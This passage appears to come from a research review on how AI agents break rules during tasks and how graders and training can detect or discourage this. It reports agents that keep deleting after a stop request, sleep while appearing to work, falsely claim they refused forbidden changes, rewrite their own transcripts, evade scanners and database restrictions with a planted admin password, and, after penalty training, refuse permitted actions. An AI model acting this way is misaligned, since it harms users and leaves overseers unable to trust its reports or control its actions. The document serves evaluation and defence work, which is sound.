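Even a single agent may exceed a cap because it misjudged how much it would need. Lin and colleagues recorded attempts by five models without a budget limit, then replayed each one up to successive points and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, underestimates were more common than overestimates. On attempts that eventually failed, the models still mostly expected success after using 60% of the budget. In a simulation, ending each attempt as soon as the model declared the task impossible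 saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens on failed attempts, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Time is especially hard for language models to track because they have no internal clock. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had pairs of models negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. They closed nearly every deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in seconds, they often did much better if told the time remaining at each turn than if told the deadline only at the start. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) similarly uses a tracker to show the agent how many tool calls it has used and how many are left.

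The AgentTime experiments gave agents tasks to work on "for a full" number of minutes or hours, which is a target rather than a limit. Across 1,991 runs, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. On the shortest request for each task, Fable ran over in 79% of runs, typically taking 1.8 times as long as requested. Fable would probably break many time limits too, although it might follow an explicit limit more closely than a target.

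Even an accurate running time doesn't prove that the agent worked the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 Astra runs with classifiable transcripts and found 14 in which the agent appeared to finish, then ran a command to sleep. A user who asked for an hour of improvements might get perhaps ten minutes of work. The user couldn't tell from the files, because an agent that kept looking for improvements and found none would leave the same files.

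### A stop request halfway through a clean-up

At 10:00, a user asks an agent to delete the 400 newsletters in a mailbox that are more than a year old. At 10:04, the user remembers that some of them contain receipts and writes "stop".

| Time | An agent that stops | An agent that continues |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Starts deleting | The same |
| 10:04 | Has deleted 180 when the request arrives | The same |
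| 10:05 | Reports that 220 remain and makes no further calls | Deletes the next batch |
| 10:09 | 220 old newsletters remain | None remain |
| Grader's test: no old newsletters remain | Fail | Pass |

The two mailboxes differ, so the violation shows in the result. But the grader's test is based on the 10:00 request and doesn't account for the stop request at 10:04, so the grader counts the 220 missing newsletters as completed work. This is a rewarded violation, meaning that the grader scores it as success. An agent that works efficiently can still pass a test while keeping to a limit on tool calls, but an agent that stops at 10:04 cannot pass this one.

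The class changes with the moment of the request and what the user asks for.

| Situation | What the agent does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 180 deleted, and the user says stop | Deletes the other 220 | Rewarded |
| 180 deleted, and the user says stop | Deletes ten more, then stops | Unchecked |
| 180 deleted, and the user says stop | Deletes ten more, then restores those ten | Traceless |
| All 400 deleted, and the user says stop | Goes on reading other messages | Traceless |
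| 180 deleted, and the user says stop and restore them | Stops but restores nothing | Checked, if the grader compares the mailbox with the original |
| 180 deleted, and the user says stop and restore them | Finishes deleting, then restores all 400 | Traceless |

In the second row, the original test fails the agent because 210 newsletters remain. The test would also have failed an agent that obeyed the user, so the low score isn't a penalty for ignoring the user. The fourth row could matter a lot to a user who wrote "stop" because the agent had started opening private letters.

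A request to restore the messages is easier to check because it specifies a new result, but the grader has to be given the request. A grader with only the original test would fail an agent that restored all the messages and pass one that deleted them all.

### What a grader needs to check a stop request

The grader needs the time of the request and a snapshot of the state at that time. Call the snapshot *sᵣ* and the final state *s*. For a plain request to stop, the grader can replace its original test with *s* = *sᵣ*. In the mailbox example, this test passes only if 220 old newsletters remain. That number has to come from the snapshot, because a faster agent might properly have deleted 300 before the request.

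*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) uses a similar approach for web tasks in which the user revises the request partway through. It grades success against the revised request and also counts the actions the agent takes between the interruption and success. A plain stop request is a revision whose goal is to leave everything as it is.

An action may already be under way when the stop request arrives. If the agent sent a command at 10:03 to delete a batch of fifty and the request came at 10:04, some of the deletions may happen after the request through no fault of the agent. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) describes this problem for servers that run language models. When a user changes the plan, output from the old plan is still waiting for delivery, and the model may still be working on that plan. The server has to revoke the old plan's permission to affect anything. If a system can't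 do this, its grader should take its snapshot after pending actions finish and record when each one started.

The harness may also hold the user's message until the current step ends. The agent can't obey a request it hasn't received, so the grader should judge the agent from the time the message reached the model. The time the user sent it is useful for judging the whole system. In a busy mailbox, new mail also arrives and other programs file it. A grader that strictly compares the mailbox with the snapshot would attribute those changes to the agent unless the records show who made each one.

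None of this detects an agent that only keeps reading after a stop request. To catch that, the grader needs a list of the agent's actions after the request. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) counts an agent as stopped only if it issues no further commands. That rule is clear, but it may be too strict when stopping safely takes one more action, such as closing a half-written file.

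### A stopped task that keeps running

Activity after a stop request doesn't always mean that the model chose to continue. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested how three command-line coding agents handle background tasks, which run while the agent does something else. The study used the same model in all three agents and checked the container's list of running processes instead of trusting what the tools reported. Each agent gave the same results in all five of its runs.

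| Agent | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | The stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running |
| Codex CLI | The stop command ended the process |
| Gemini CLI | The agent could list background processes but had no tool to stop them |

In Claude Code, the task's identifier referred to a wrapper around the process, so removing the task left the process running. The experiment ran each agent only five times, and the results apply to particular versions. It also tested the tool an agent uses to stop its own background tasks, not the button or message a user would use to interrupt the agent.

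Suppose the agent in the mailbox example had started a background script to delete the newsletters. When the user writes "stop", the agent calls its stop tool, receives confirmation, and tells the user that the deletion has ended, but the script keeps running. By 10:09 all the old newsletters are gone, the original grader passes the attempt, and the mailbox looks the same as if the model had ignored the request. The trajectory shows that the model tried to stop, but it also contains the tool's false report of success. Someone would have to look at the process list to find out what happened.

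It also matters when the grader inspects the mailbox. At 10:05 it might find 190 newsletters deleted, and four minutes later all 400. If the harness shuts down the container as soon as the agent's session ends, the script stops too, and the problem never appears in testing as it could on a user's own computer, where nothing shuts the container down.

Li and colleagues also found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session transcripts when running without permission checks. A grader therefore can't rely on a stop time or spending total recorded only in those transcripts.

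## What does outcome-only training do to a rule the grader cannot see?

Suppose a developer trains an agent on thousands of bugs like the one in SymPy. Every instruction forbids web searches, but the reward depends only on whether the tests pass. This reward doesn't directly encourage the agent to follow the ban or to break it. The effect of training depends mainly on whether attempts that break the ban pass more often than attempts that follow it.

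### Eight attempts at one bug

Developers often train agents with group-relative methods, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's credit is its reward minus the group's mean. Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its credit is positive and less likely if it is negative. Some versions also divide the credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes its size but not its sign.

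Take a group of eight attempts in which four follow the ban on web searches and four break it.

| | Equal pass rates | Violators pass more often |
|---|---|---|
| Violating attempts that pass | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Compliant attempts that pass | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Group mean | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Credit for each pass | +0.5 | +0.375 |
| Credit for each fail | −0.5 | −0.625 |
| Average credit for violating | 0 | +0.125 |
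| Average credit for complying | 0 | −0.125 |

When pass rates are equal, training favours neither kind of attempt. In the second column it favours searching, although the grader has no information about searches.

In general, let *v* be the share of attempts that break the rule, *p*ᵥ their pass rate, and *p*꜀ the pass rate of the compliant attempts. The group mean is *v* · *p*ᵥ + (1 − *v*) · *p*꜀, so the average credit for violating is

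*p*ᵥ − [*v* · *p*ᵥ + (1 − *v*) · *p*꜀] = (1 − *v*)(*p*ᵥ − *p*꜀),

and the average credit for complying is −*v*(*p*ᵥ − *p*꜀). As long as a group contains both kinds of attempt, the signs depend only on which kind passes more often. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) proves a more general result. Under its assumptions, the normalised covariance between a model's safety score and its success rate limits how far training can move the safety score, and the score doesn't move at all if the two are independent. For a rule that an attempt either follows or breaks, the covariance between violating and passing is *v*(1 − *v*)(*p*ᵥ − *p*꜀). It is zero in the first column and 0.0625 in the second.

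A checked violation lowers *p*ᵥ, and a rewarded violation raises it. Traceless and unchecked violations can do either, because breaking a rule may change how often the agent reaches a passing state. An agent that copies the official fix from the web will probably pass more often than one that has to work it out. A ban on `grep` may not affect how often the agent passes if another search command works just as well. Following a rule can also take extra steps, so if the training software limits the steps in each attempt, an agent that opens fifty files one at a time may run out before it finishes.

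Outcome-only training can make a violation more common even if the violation doesn't improve the outcome. Suppose agents that try more commands fix more bugs, but are also more likely to run a forbidden command. Training them to fix bugs makes them try more commands, so they run the forbidden one more often too.

Luck alone can also make the agent drift a little towards violating or complying, and nothing in the reward corrects the drift. Suppose each of the eight attempts in a group has a 50% chance of passing. The four violating attempts and the four compliant ones then get the same number of passes in only 27% of groups. In the others, luck gives one side positive credit. This accidental credit is typically 0.18, larger than the 0.125 in the table. Averaged over 100 groups, it shrinks to about 0.018, while a real advantage for violators stays at 0.125.

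The formula also shows that outcome-only training can't directly change a habit when every attempt breaks the rule. In that case *v* is 1, and the average credit for violating is zero because the procedure has no compliant attempt to compare with the others.

### Adding a penalty for single actions

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, study training in which a program also scores the agent's individual actions. They start from the fact that a group teaches the agent nothing if all its attempts receive the same reward. This happens on hard tasks, where every attempt fails, and on easy ones, where every attempt passes. Let *O* be the outcome reward, Φ a score for the path the agent took, and β the weight of that score, so that *R* = *O* + βΦ. The variance of the reward within a group is then

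Var(*R*) = Var(*O*) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(*O*, Φ).

If every attempt fails, *O* is the same for all of them and only the middle term remains. For example, suppose four attempts at a bug all fail, and two of them run a destructive command. With Φ = −1 for those two, Φ = 0 for the others and β = 0.5, the rewards are −0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0. The mean is −0.25, so each destructive attempt gets a credit of −0.25 and each of the others gets +0.25, and the agent can learn to avoid the command even though no attempt fixed the bug.

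Reward variance shows whether training can change the agent, but not in which direction. In the second column of the table above, the outcome reward varies a lot, and violating attempts earn more on average. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward of each violating attempt would reverse the average credits, to −0.125 for violating and +0.125 for complying. With a penalty below 0.25, violating attempts would still earn more on average.

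In Li and Shi's method, the path score comes from a rule engine, a program that checks each action against the state just before it. The engine penalizes the tokens of any call the agent makes before meeting a required precondition, and credits the action when the agent does the required check. These scores are more precise than an outcome reward, which credits the whole attempt at once. The method scales the path scores and outcome rewards separately before combining them, so that neither outweighs the other. Training begins with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour, and the method phases out the path scores once the agent complies reliably.

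Li and Shi's main experiments use simple system-administration and customer-service tasks as stand-ins for real work. The rules include checking a precondition before acting, not repeating a request right after it is refused, and reading something before changing it. The models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Agents trained only on outcomes learned to solve new tasks of the same kind, but broke a rule in nearly every episode (one attempt at a task). When the path scores were added to training, almost all episodes were free of violations and success remained high. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they didn't comply by doing less.

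They then trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on Terminal-Bench. The engine penalised destructive shell commands, such as those that delete a whole directory or drop a database. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five training runs.

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% ± 7.6 | 9.7% ± 6.0 |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
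| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

The penalty cut violations by a factor of more than five, with no clear change in the very low success rate. Violations per productive action fell even more, from about 0.9 to about 0.05. Many of these violations leave evidence that the grader doesn't check, such as a deleted directory that is still missing at the end.

### Did outcome-only training cause the violations?

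Li and Shi compare two kinds of training on Terminal-Bench but don't give the model's violation rate before training. So few attempts succeeded that many groups probably contained only failures, and in those groups the outcome reward had no effect. The 3.71 violations per episode could therefore be close to the model's starting rate.

On the simpler tasks, the share of episodes without violations rose "from near zero" in the runs with path scores. If the outcome-only runs started from the same point, the models were already breaking the rules before training, and outcome-only training did not stop them.

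A separate bug-fixing experiment does follow behaviour from the start of training. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice with each reward, and it solved essentially none of the bugs. Under the outcome reward alone, it took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With path scores, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other, and the model less often repeated failed commands or edited code without testing it. Li and Shi acknowledge that part of the increase is by construction, because the path scores reward productive edits and test runs. But the lack of change under the outcome reward alone matches what the calculation predicts for an agent that always fails.

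Li and Shi describe the rules as outcome-neutral, meaning that following or breaking them doesn't determine whether the agent succeeds. They also write that breaking such rules often increases apparent success. These two cases are the columns of the first table. Training should leave the violation rate roughly unchanged for a neutral rule, apart from drift, but raise it for a rule that makes success less likely. Comparing the pass rates of compliant and violating attempts would show which case applies.

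### Why a penalty alone taught the agent to do nothing

If training only penalises violations, an agent scores 0 by doing nothing and less than 0 whenever it breaks a rule. Its best strategy is to do nothing, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. They tested this on mathematical proofs with a 30-billion-parameter model, penalising every step that the proof checker rejected. With only this penalty, success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. When they added a reward for progress, two of the three runs still collapsed and the third reached a success rate of 1.0.

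An outcome reward gives the agent a reason to act, but only if it sometimes succeeds. Suppose an attempt has a 20% chance of a 0.5 penalty, an average cost of 0.1. An agent that passes half its tasks still earns 0.4 per attempt, while one that passes 2% loses 0.08 per attempt and would do better to stop. Li and Shi give four rules for avoiding the trap:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps.
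2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and use the penalty only to influence how the agent does the task.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action. Without this credit, their agents learned more slowly and less reliably.
4. Make sure that the agent sometimes complies early in training, and that it can't satisfy the check without complying.

The fourth rule comes partly from a task in which the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The agent never read the access file, even when its prompt contained the rule, so there was no compliant behaviour for rewards to reinforce. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended with zero success. After a single demonstration, the agent solved all the held-out tasks.

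The evidence against replacing the rule engine with the model's own judgment is weaker. In a customer-service test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the rule engine's penalties averaged 0.38 violations per episode, with a success rate of 0.33. When the model judged its own actions, it averaged 0.94 violations, with a success rate of 0. But the standard deviation of the first success rate was 0.47, which is what one completely successful run and two complete failures would give.

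Even with an outcome reward, a badly chosen penalty can make an agent passive. When Li and Shi penalized an airline customer service agent for breaking generic rules about reading before writing, the agent soon stopped making the risky calls. Rules taken from the airline's own policy avoided this, but on average the agent did no better than with the outcome reward alone.

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, found a similar failure on τ²-bench with preference training, which makes a preferred attempt more likely than a rejected one. A program chose the rejected attempts by checking them against the airline's policy. In 60 simulations after this stage, the agent made no calls that changed the database. It still passed 31.7% of them, down from 40.0% before the stage but above the original model's 21.7%, because doing nothing is enough to pass some of the airline tasks. The rejected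 attempts had mostly contained the kinds of call that the other tasks required.

Part of the improvement in Yu's main experiment also came from agents avoiding actions even when they were permitted. One trained agent went from 24.4 permitted money transfers per 100 attempts to 2.2. The training data had no accepted examples of legitimate transfers from which the agent could learn when a transfer was allowed. But the agent also stopped creating calendar events for travel tasks, although the data contained 25 legitimate uses, so examples alone weren't enough to prevent avoidance.

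### From small models to frontier agents

In Li and Shi's most realistic test of penalties, the model solves about one task in ten. They expect the method to work at higher success rates too, since some attempts will still contain violations, but they haven't tested it on a highly capable model. A model that solves half its tasks gets far more information from the outcome reward, so any advantage from breaking a rule has more chances to affect what it learns.

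Frontier models begin outcome-only training having already learned to follow many explicit instructions. Two of the three agents tested with read-only files never bypassed the lock when a written rule forbade it. If an agent breaks a rule in only 1% of attempts, about 92% of groups of eight contain no violation, so training rarely affects how often the agent breaks it. But if a group contains one violation, and breaking the rule raises the chance of passing from 50% to 75%, the violation's average credit is about 0.22, compared with 0.125 in the example with equal numbers of violating and compliant attempts. Outcome-only training could therefore have little effect on a rare violation for a long time, then reinforce it quickly once it becomes more common.

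Hand-written penalties cover only actions that somebody anticipated and could describe to a program. A program can easily match a command that deletes a directory, but listing every way of publishing a result outside the company is much harder. A capable agent may also find a way around the check, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it split an authentication token to get past a scanner. Tests on small models that rarely solve their tasks are weak evidence that a penalty would withstand an agent looking for ways around it.

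### Does ignoring behaviour make non-compliance inevitable?

Shin argues that non-compliance is "structurally inevitable" when training rewards an assistant's text and ignores its behaviour. The theorem is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and training favours the kind they prefer. It has three assumptions:

- A1: the user's benefit depends on what the assistant does, and on its text only through that.
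- A2: the reward depends only on the text.
- A3: among the policies with the highest reward, behaviour still varies between sessions with the same text.

The conclusion is that, on average, the assistant promises to follow the procedure more often than it follows it.

The proof first shows that the reward can't track the user's benefit, because the same text can accompany a session that complies and one that doesn't. It then constructs a second policy that writes the same text, and so earns the same reward, but always behaves in the way that benefits the user most. If following the procedure is what benefits the user, an assistant can therefore comply every time and still earn the maximum reward, which counts against the idea that outcome-only training inevitably leads to violations.

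Shin argues informally that this leads to non-compliance. Promises are rewarded, so the assistant learns to make them, while its behaviour moves towards shortcuts that minimise a "latent cost". The reward doesn't include this cost, so something else has to make shortcuts more likely, such as a limit on steps or a preference the model already had. The theorem doesn't assume any such factor.

A3 could supply the missing part, but that depends on what varies. If only the order in which the assistant opens the files varies, an assistant that always promises and always complies can satisfy A3, and the gap is zero. If compliance varies, A3 already amounts to assuming that every optimal policy sometimes breaks the rule. An assistant that always promises would then have a positive gap, but it could be as small as one session in ten thousand.

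The second reading also conflicts with Shin's own main result, in which compliance didn't vary. The assistant never complied in the sessions that simply asked for the files to be checked, or in another 45 sessions at three temperature settings, which control how random the model's choices are.

Several ordinary situations fall outside the argument:

- Compliance costs nothing. If the permitted search command is as quick and as good as `grep`, the agent has no shortcut to prefer.
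- The agent already complies. With equal pass rates, the average credit is zero and training has no systematic tendency to remove the habit.
- Compliance improves the result. An agent that opens each file may find errors that a batch tool misses, so its report earns more. The text then depends on the behaviour, and the reward does too.

Outcome-only training of agents also breaks A2, because the grader inspects files or a database that the agent's actions produced. The argument must therefore refer to the final state instead of the text. The grader can't distinguish two attempts that end in the same state, but the approach used in one may still reach a passing state more often.

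Some training methods explicitly protect old habits by penalising the model for moving away from its starting version. If π₀(*T*) is the starting probability of trajectory *T* and β now stands for the strength of that penalty, the ideal result in a deterministic environment is

π(*T*) ∝ π₀(*T*) · exp(*R*(*T*)/β).

Two trajectories with the same reward keep the same relative probability after training. If the starting model was nine times as likely to write a particular fix without searching as it was to search and write the same fix, the trained model would be too.

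Protecting a habit is harder when the new reward works against it. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained a model on mathematics and then on following instructions, with penalties of different strengths. Weaker penalties only delayed the loss of mathematical performance, while the strongest largely preserved it but gave the smallest gains in following instructions.

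Shin also ran a 24-session pilot in which two small models learned from examples of compliant behaviour. They chose the right tool 67% of the time but never completed the whole procedure. Shin suggests that earlier training on text was the obstacle, but the models may have been too weak to finish.

### Rule-following before and after training

A direct test has to measure the same model before and after training on results alone. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) does this with tasks where crossing a stated boundary can help the agent but isn't necessary to finish. The agent is told the requirements. The table shows how often it completed the task safely when its permissions were restricted.

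| Version of the agent | Safe completions |
|---|---|
| Before training | 72.9% |
| After training on the task reward alone | 25.0% |
| After training that also penalises violations | 91.7% |

This is strong evidence that outcome-only training can erode compliance with a rule in the situation where the credit calculation predicts it. The tasks were designed so that breaking the rule helped the agent succeed, so the size of the fall in compliance doesn't carry over to rules that barely hinder the agent. The penalty removed part of the reward from any attempt that broke the rule. The agent trained with it also did more authorised work than the original and used additional resources when its permissions expanded, so it had evidently not learned to comply by doing nothing.

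Yu, by contrast, found fewer violations after training. The experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text returned by tools can contain planted instructions, such as an order to send money to a stranger. Yu had Qwen3-8B attempt the training tasks, then trained it on its own successful attempts without checking whether they had followed the rules. On held-out tasks, the share of attempts with a violation fell from 37.2% to 30.8%.

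Training only on successful attempts works much like group-relative credit. In the group where violators pass more often, three of the five successful attempts are violations, so the training data contain 60% violations instead of 50%. In AgentDojo, violators probably passed less often, since an agent that follows a planted instruction may neglect the user's request. Only 71 of the 570 successful training attempts contained a violation, and even that count is somewhat too high, because in 26 of them the checking program flagged a call the user had requested. The drop in violations comes from a single training run, and this method is simpler than full reinforcement learning, but the result shows that a success signal can reduce violations without any check of the rule.

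Further training changed the violation rate only when the rejected attempts contained violations. Each version below started from a model that had been trained on successful, compliant attempts and had a violation rate of 28.8%.

| Rejected attempts used in training | Share that broke a rule | Violation rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without a violation | 0% | 31.9% |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% |
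| Attempts with a violation | 100% | 10.3% |

Learning from ordinary failures did nothing for compliance. The middle version improved because many of its failures happened to be violations too.

Wei and colleagues tested whether training a model on mathematical answers affects how well it follows rules about the form of a response, such as its length or the words it must contain. The mathematics grader checks only the final answer, so it gives no credit for following these rules. Before and after training, they sampled 32 responses to each prompt in two instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval and IFBench. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

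| Model and benchmark | Average success rate | Prompts with at least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

On average, the models followed the rules more often after training, even though the training never checked whether they did. But the number of prompts on which they failed all 32 attempts also rose. Where a model had sometimes succeeded before, it moved towards succeeding every time or failing every time. The average can therefore improve while a model almost entirely stops following some instructions.

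The study ran each training setup only once, and its rules concern the finished response rather than how an agent works, so it is only indirect evidence about tool bans or permissions. The same pattern would still matter for both. Once a model has almost stopped following a rule, a developer who adds a check for it will get groups in which every attempt fails. All the credits in such a group are zero, so the model learns nothing from the new check.

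## What other evidence would reveal the violations?

A developer can penalise a broken rule only after finding evidence of it. Test results rarely contain that evidence, but it often exists in files the tests ignore, in the harness's log, or in a message the user sent halfway through the attempt. The table gives some examples.

| Class | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | The agent changes a second module that no test covers | A comparison of every file before and after the attempt |
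| Traceless | The agent searches the web, then writes a fix it could have worked out alone | A log of network requests, kept outside the container |
| Traceless | The agent makes sixty tool calls instead of twenty | The harness's count |
| Rewarded | The agent goes on deleting newsletters after the user writes "stop" | The message, the time it arrived, and the times of the deletions |

### Comparing the whole state before and after

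A test for a single task usually inspects the records that the task should change. To find other changes, a grader can copy the whole environment before the attempt, copy it again afterwards, and list every difference. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark built on replicas of services such as Slack and Google Calendar, does this with each record's primary key, an identifier that no other record in the table shares. It looks for three kinds of difference:

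- Inserts are records that exist only afterwards.
- Deletes are records that existed only before.
- Updates are pairs of records with the same key and different contents.

Let *D* be the set of all these differences, *E* the changes the task requires, and *A* the changes it allows. An attempt passes if

*E* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *A*.

The first half means that the agent did all the required work, and the second half means that it changed nothing it shouldn't have. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting to Tuesday, and the agent also deletes another meeting that clashes with the new time. The required change is in *D*, so the attempt passes a test that checks only the meeting's date. But the deletion is in *D* and not in *A*, so the attempt fails the full comparison.

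AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark for coding agents that operate apps, also tests for unintended changes. According to *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), its state tests detect these changes while accepting alternative solutions. In the formula, *A* can therefore contain more than *E*, which gives the agent some freedom in how it does the job. The paper also introduces ThinkingBox-Bench, which applies the same principle to 507 business tasks. An attempt passes only if it passes every check for its task, and the checks reject extra effects as well as wrong or missing ones.

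Comparing the complete database with a list of permitted edits can reveal violations that a benchmark's own tests miss, as Khurdi (2026) shows in *No Task Fails Every Time*. In one task, an agent must not make a change to an IT system until an advisory board has approved it. The benchmark's tests check the change's status and whether the agent reopened a related incident. Khurdi's comparison found 58 attempts with edits that were not on the list. The benchmark failed the 37 that altered the change's status and passed the 21 that did not. In at least 18 of those 21, the agent had edited text such as the change's description, its closing notes or a work note.

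These 21 are unchecked violations, though perhaps not all are serious. Khurdi calls every such edit damage, but an unrequested work note might do no harm. The comparison shows only that the edit wasn't on the list, so how well it identifies damage depends on what the list includes.

The comparison also has to ignore changes that the agent didn't cause. Khurdi repeated identical sequences of actions in fresh databases, found that only clock times differed, and excluded the columns that recorded them. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, damaged each database on purpose and confirmed that their comparison detected it. They compared user permissions and settings as well as data, because an agent could shorten a retention period and cause the database to delete records later.

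The transcripts showed agents deleting records that the main measure missed because it tracked only every fiftieth one, so the researchers added a broader measure. The scorer also wrongly counted a table as lost when an agent had only renamed it and every row was intact.

A clean comparison on one attempt is also weak evidence that an agent's other attempts were clean. Claude Opus 4.6 made a forbidden change in 5 of 32 attempts at Khurdi's approval task, so a single attempt would have looked clean about 84% of the time. At that rate, an evaluator needs about 18 attempts to have more than a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden change.

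### Records that the agent cannot change

Comparing states can't reveal a forbidden read or a change that the agent later reversed. To detect these, the grader needs a record made during the attempt, which serves as the history variable described earlier. The harness's log of tool calls is the obvious record to use, but some rules need a more detailed one.

| Rule | Record | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
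| Do not use a certain tool | Tool calls and their arguments | In the harness |
| Do not open the password file | Every file that a process opens | In the operating system, outside the container |
| Make no network requests | Every connection | In a proxy that carries all the container's traffic |
| Spend at most $5 | A running total | With the harness or the seller |
| Ask before changing a booking | Messages and tool calls, with their times | In the harness |

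The second and third rows cover actions inside scripts, which a log of commands may miss. A script has to go through the operating system to open a file or a connection, so a record at that level includes those actions. However, if the connection is encrypted, the record may show which site the agent contacted but not what it read there. It can also show that a program opened the password file without showing whether the password reached the model.

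A developer can also make the log more complete by giving the agent fewer ways to act. In the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, the agent could run a database statement, list what the database contained, or submit a report. It had no shell, so it couldn't hide a database operation inside a script.

Even a complete log needs careful interpretation. Kaya and colleagues' program for spotting attempted damage missed some updates in databases that don't use SQL, the standard query language. It also flagged deletions that the user had asked for, and did so in 90% of trials of a task that requested a deletion. To tell requested deletions from violations, a grader has to compare the log with the user's instructions.

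An agent's own account of its actions is less reliable than a log. In 12 of 16 attempts at the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change and then said it had refused to. A grader that relied on these statements would have missed the violations. The problem seems to be specific to particular models, since Khurdi found only one such case in 16 damaging attempts by gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2, and none in five by Opus 4.6.

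Agents' reports are also often missing. Kaya and colleagues found no usable account in at least 20% of the trials that caused damage, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before writing one. At least 4% of the reports agents did write left out or denied the change. The models were small, so these rates may not hold for stronger agents.

### Stand-in tools that record forbidden attempts

A log shows a forbidden call only if the agent makes one, which may rarely happen in ordinary use. A tester can give the agent more opportunities to make one by adding a harmless imitation of a forbidden tool, which records any call and returns a refusal.

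Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, used this method on ten systems where several agents share the work. In an airline's customer service system, for example, one agent answers questions and another changes seats. For each combination of an agent and a tool outside its role, a language model had up to five tries at writing a request that would tempt the agent to use the tool. The request could not name the tool. In 23 of the 248 combinations (9.3%), the agent made a forbidden call. In one case, a request for recent viral posts led a social media agent to try a web search, which was outside its role.

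Kahani and Bagherzadeh require a recorded event, such as an attempted call or an explicit refusal, as evidence that a restriction works. The absence of a call isn't enough, because the test may never have given the agent a reason to make one. Four of the ten systems produced no targeted violation, which shows only that these requests didn't elicit one.

The 9.3% comes from requests designed to tempt the agents, so it doesn't measure how often they disobey in normal use. The researchers ran the test once, on GPT-4.1 mini, an old model by current standards. The 248 combinations also include every pairing of an agent and a tool that the system's design did not allow. An agent that used such a tool stepped outside its role, but it hadn't necessarily ignored a written ban.

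Stand-in tools are therefore most useful for finding weaknesses before release.

### Giving the grader the instruction and its time

The final state already contains evidence of many rewarded violations, such as adding a requested feature to a settings file the user told the agent not to edit. A grader that has the user's rule can penalise the edit instead of rewarding it.

When a rule applies to only part of an attempt, the grader also needs times. Suppose a developer bans edits to the settings file at 14:00 and lifts the ban at 14:20. An edit at 14:10 breaks the rule and an edit at 14:25 doesn't, although both can leave identical files. If a rule is in force from time *r* until time *u*, an attempt breaks it when the record contains a forbidden action at some time *t* with

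*r* ≤ *t* < *u*.

The grader therefore needs both of the developer's messages and a record of when each edit happened. A plain request to stop works the same way, except that it has no end time.

Whether a write is a violation depends on the instruction. In one of Kaya and colleagues' tasks, the user says that a code freeze is in effect until Monday and asks only how many orders customers have cancelled. The harness records any write during such a task as a violation. In another task, the user asks the agent to mark an order as shipped, so the grader should look for a write.

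### Making a violation impossible

A developer who can block a forbidden action doesn't need to detect it. The harness can leave out the search tool, and the container can run without a network connection. Shin took this approach by removing the batch-reading tool. An operating system can also mount a directory read-only. This is stronger than marking the files read-only, as long as the agent lacks permission to remount the directory. In Lim and Neo's experiments, agents often tried to change the permissions of protected files.

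Kaya and colleagues tested a common form of prevention, database accounts with limited rights. Four small open-weight models worked on hazardous tasks, such as freeing disk space or cleaning up test data. They first used each database's default account, then one that mostly followed the vendor's advice on granting minimal rights. The table shows how often the models permanently destroyed original records in four of the databases, with 432 trials per cell.

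| Database | Default account | Restricted account |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kafka | 3.2% | 0% |
| MySQL | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| PostgreSQL | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Nearly all the Valkey losses came from commands that empty a whole database, which the restricted account couldn't run. In MySQL and PostgreSQL, most losses came from ordinary deletions and updates, which the account still allowed because applications need them. The researchers chose this measure after seeing their first results, and the trials cover only about a dozen kinds of task, so the explanation is more reliable than the exact percentages.

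Agents also found other ways to do what the database had blocked. In the disk space task, the restricted account couldn't empty or remove a whole table. After the database refused such a command, agents deleted rows from the same table one statement at a time in 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Across all tasks with restricted accounts, agents got around the limits in 24 of 4,032 trials by using an administrator's password that the researchers had planted in a table.

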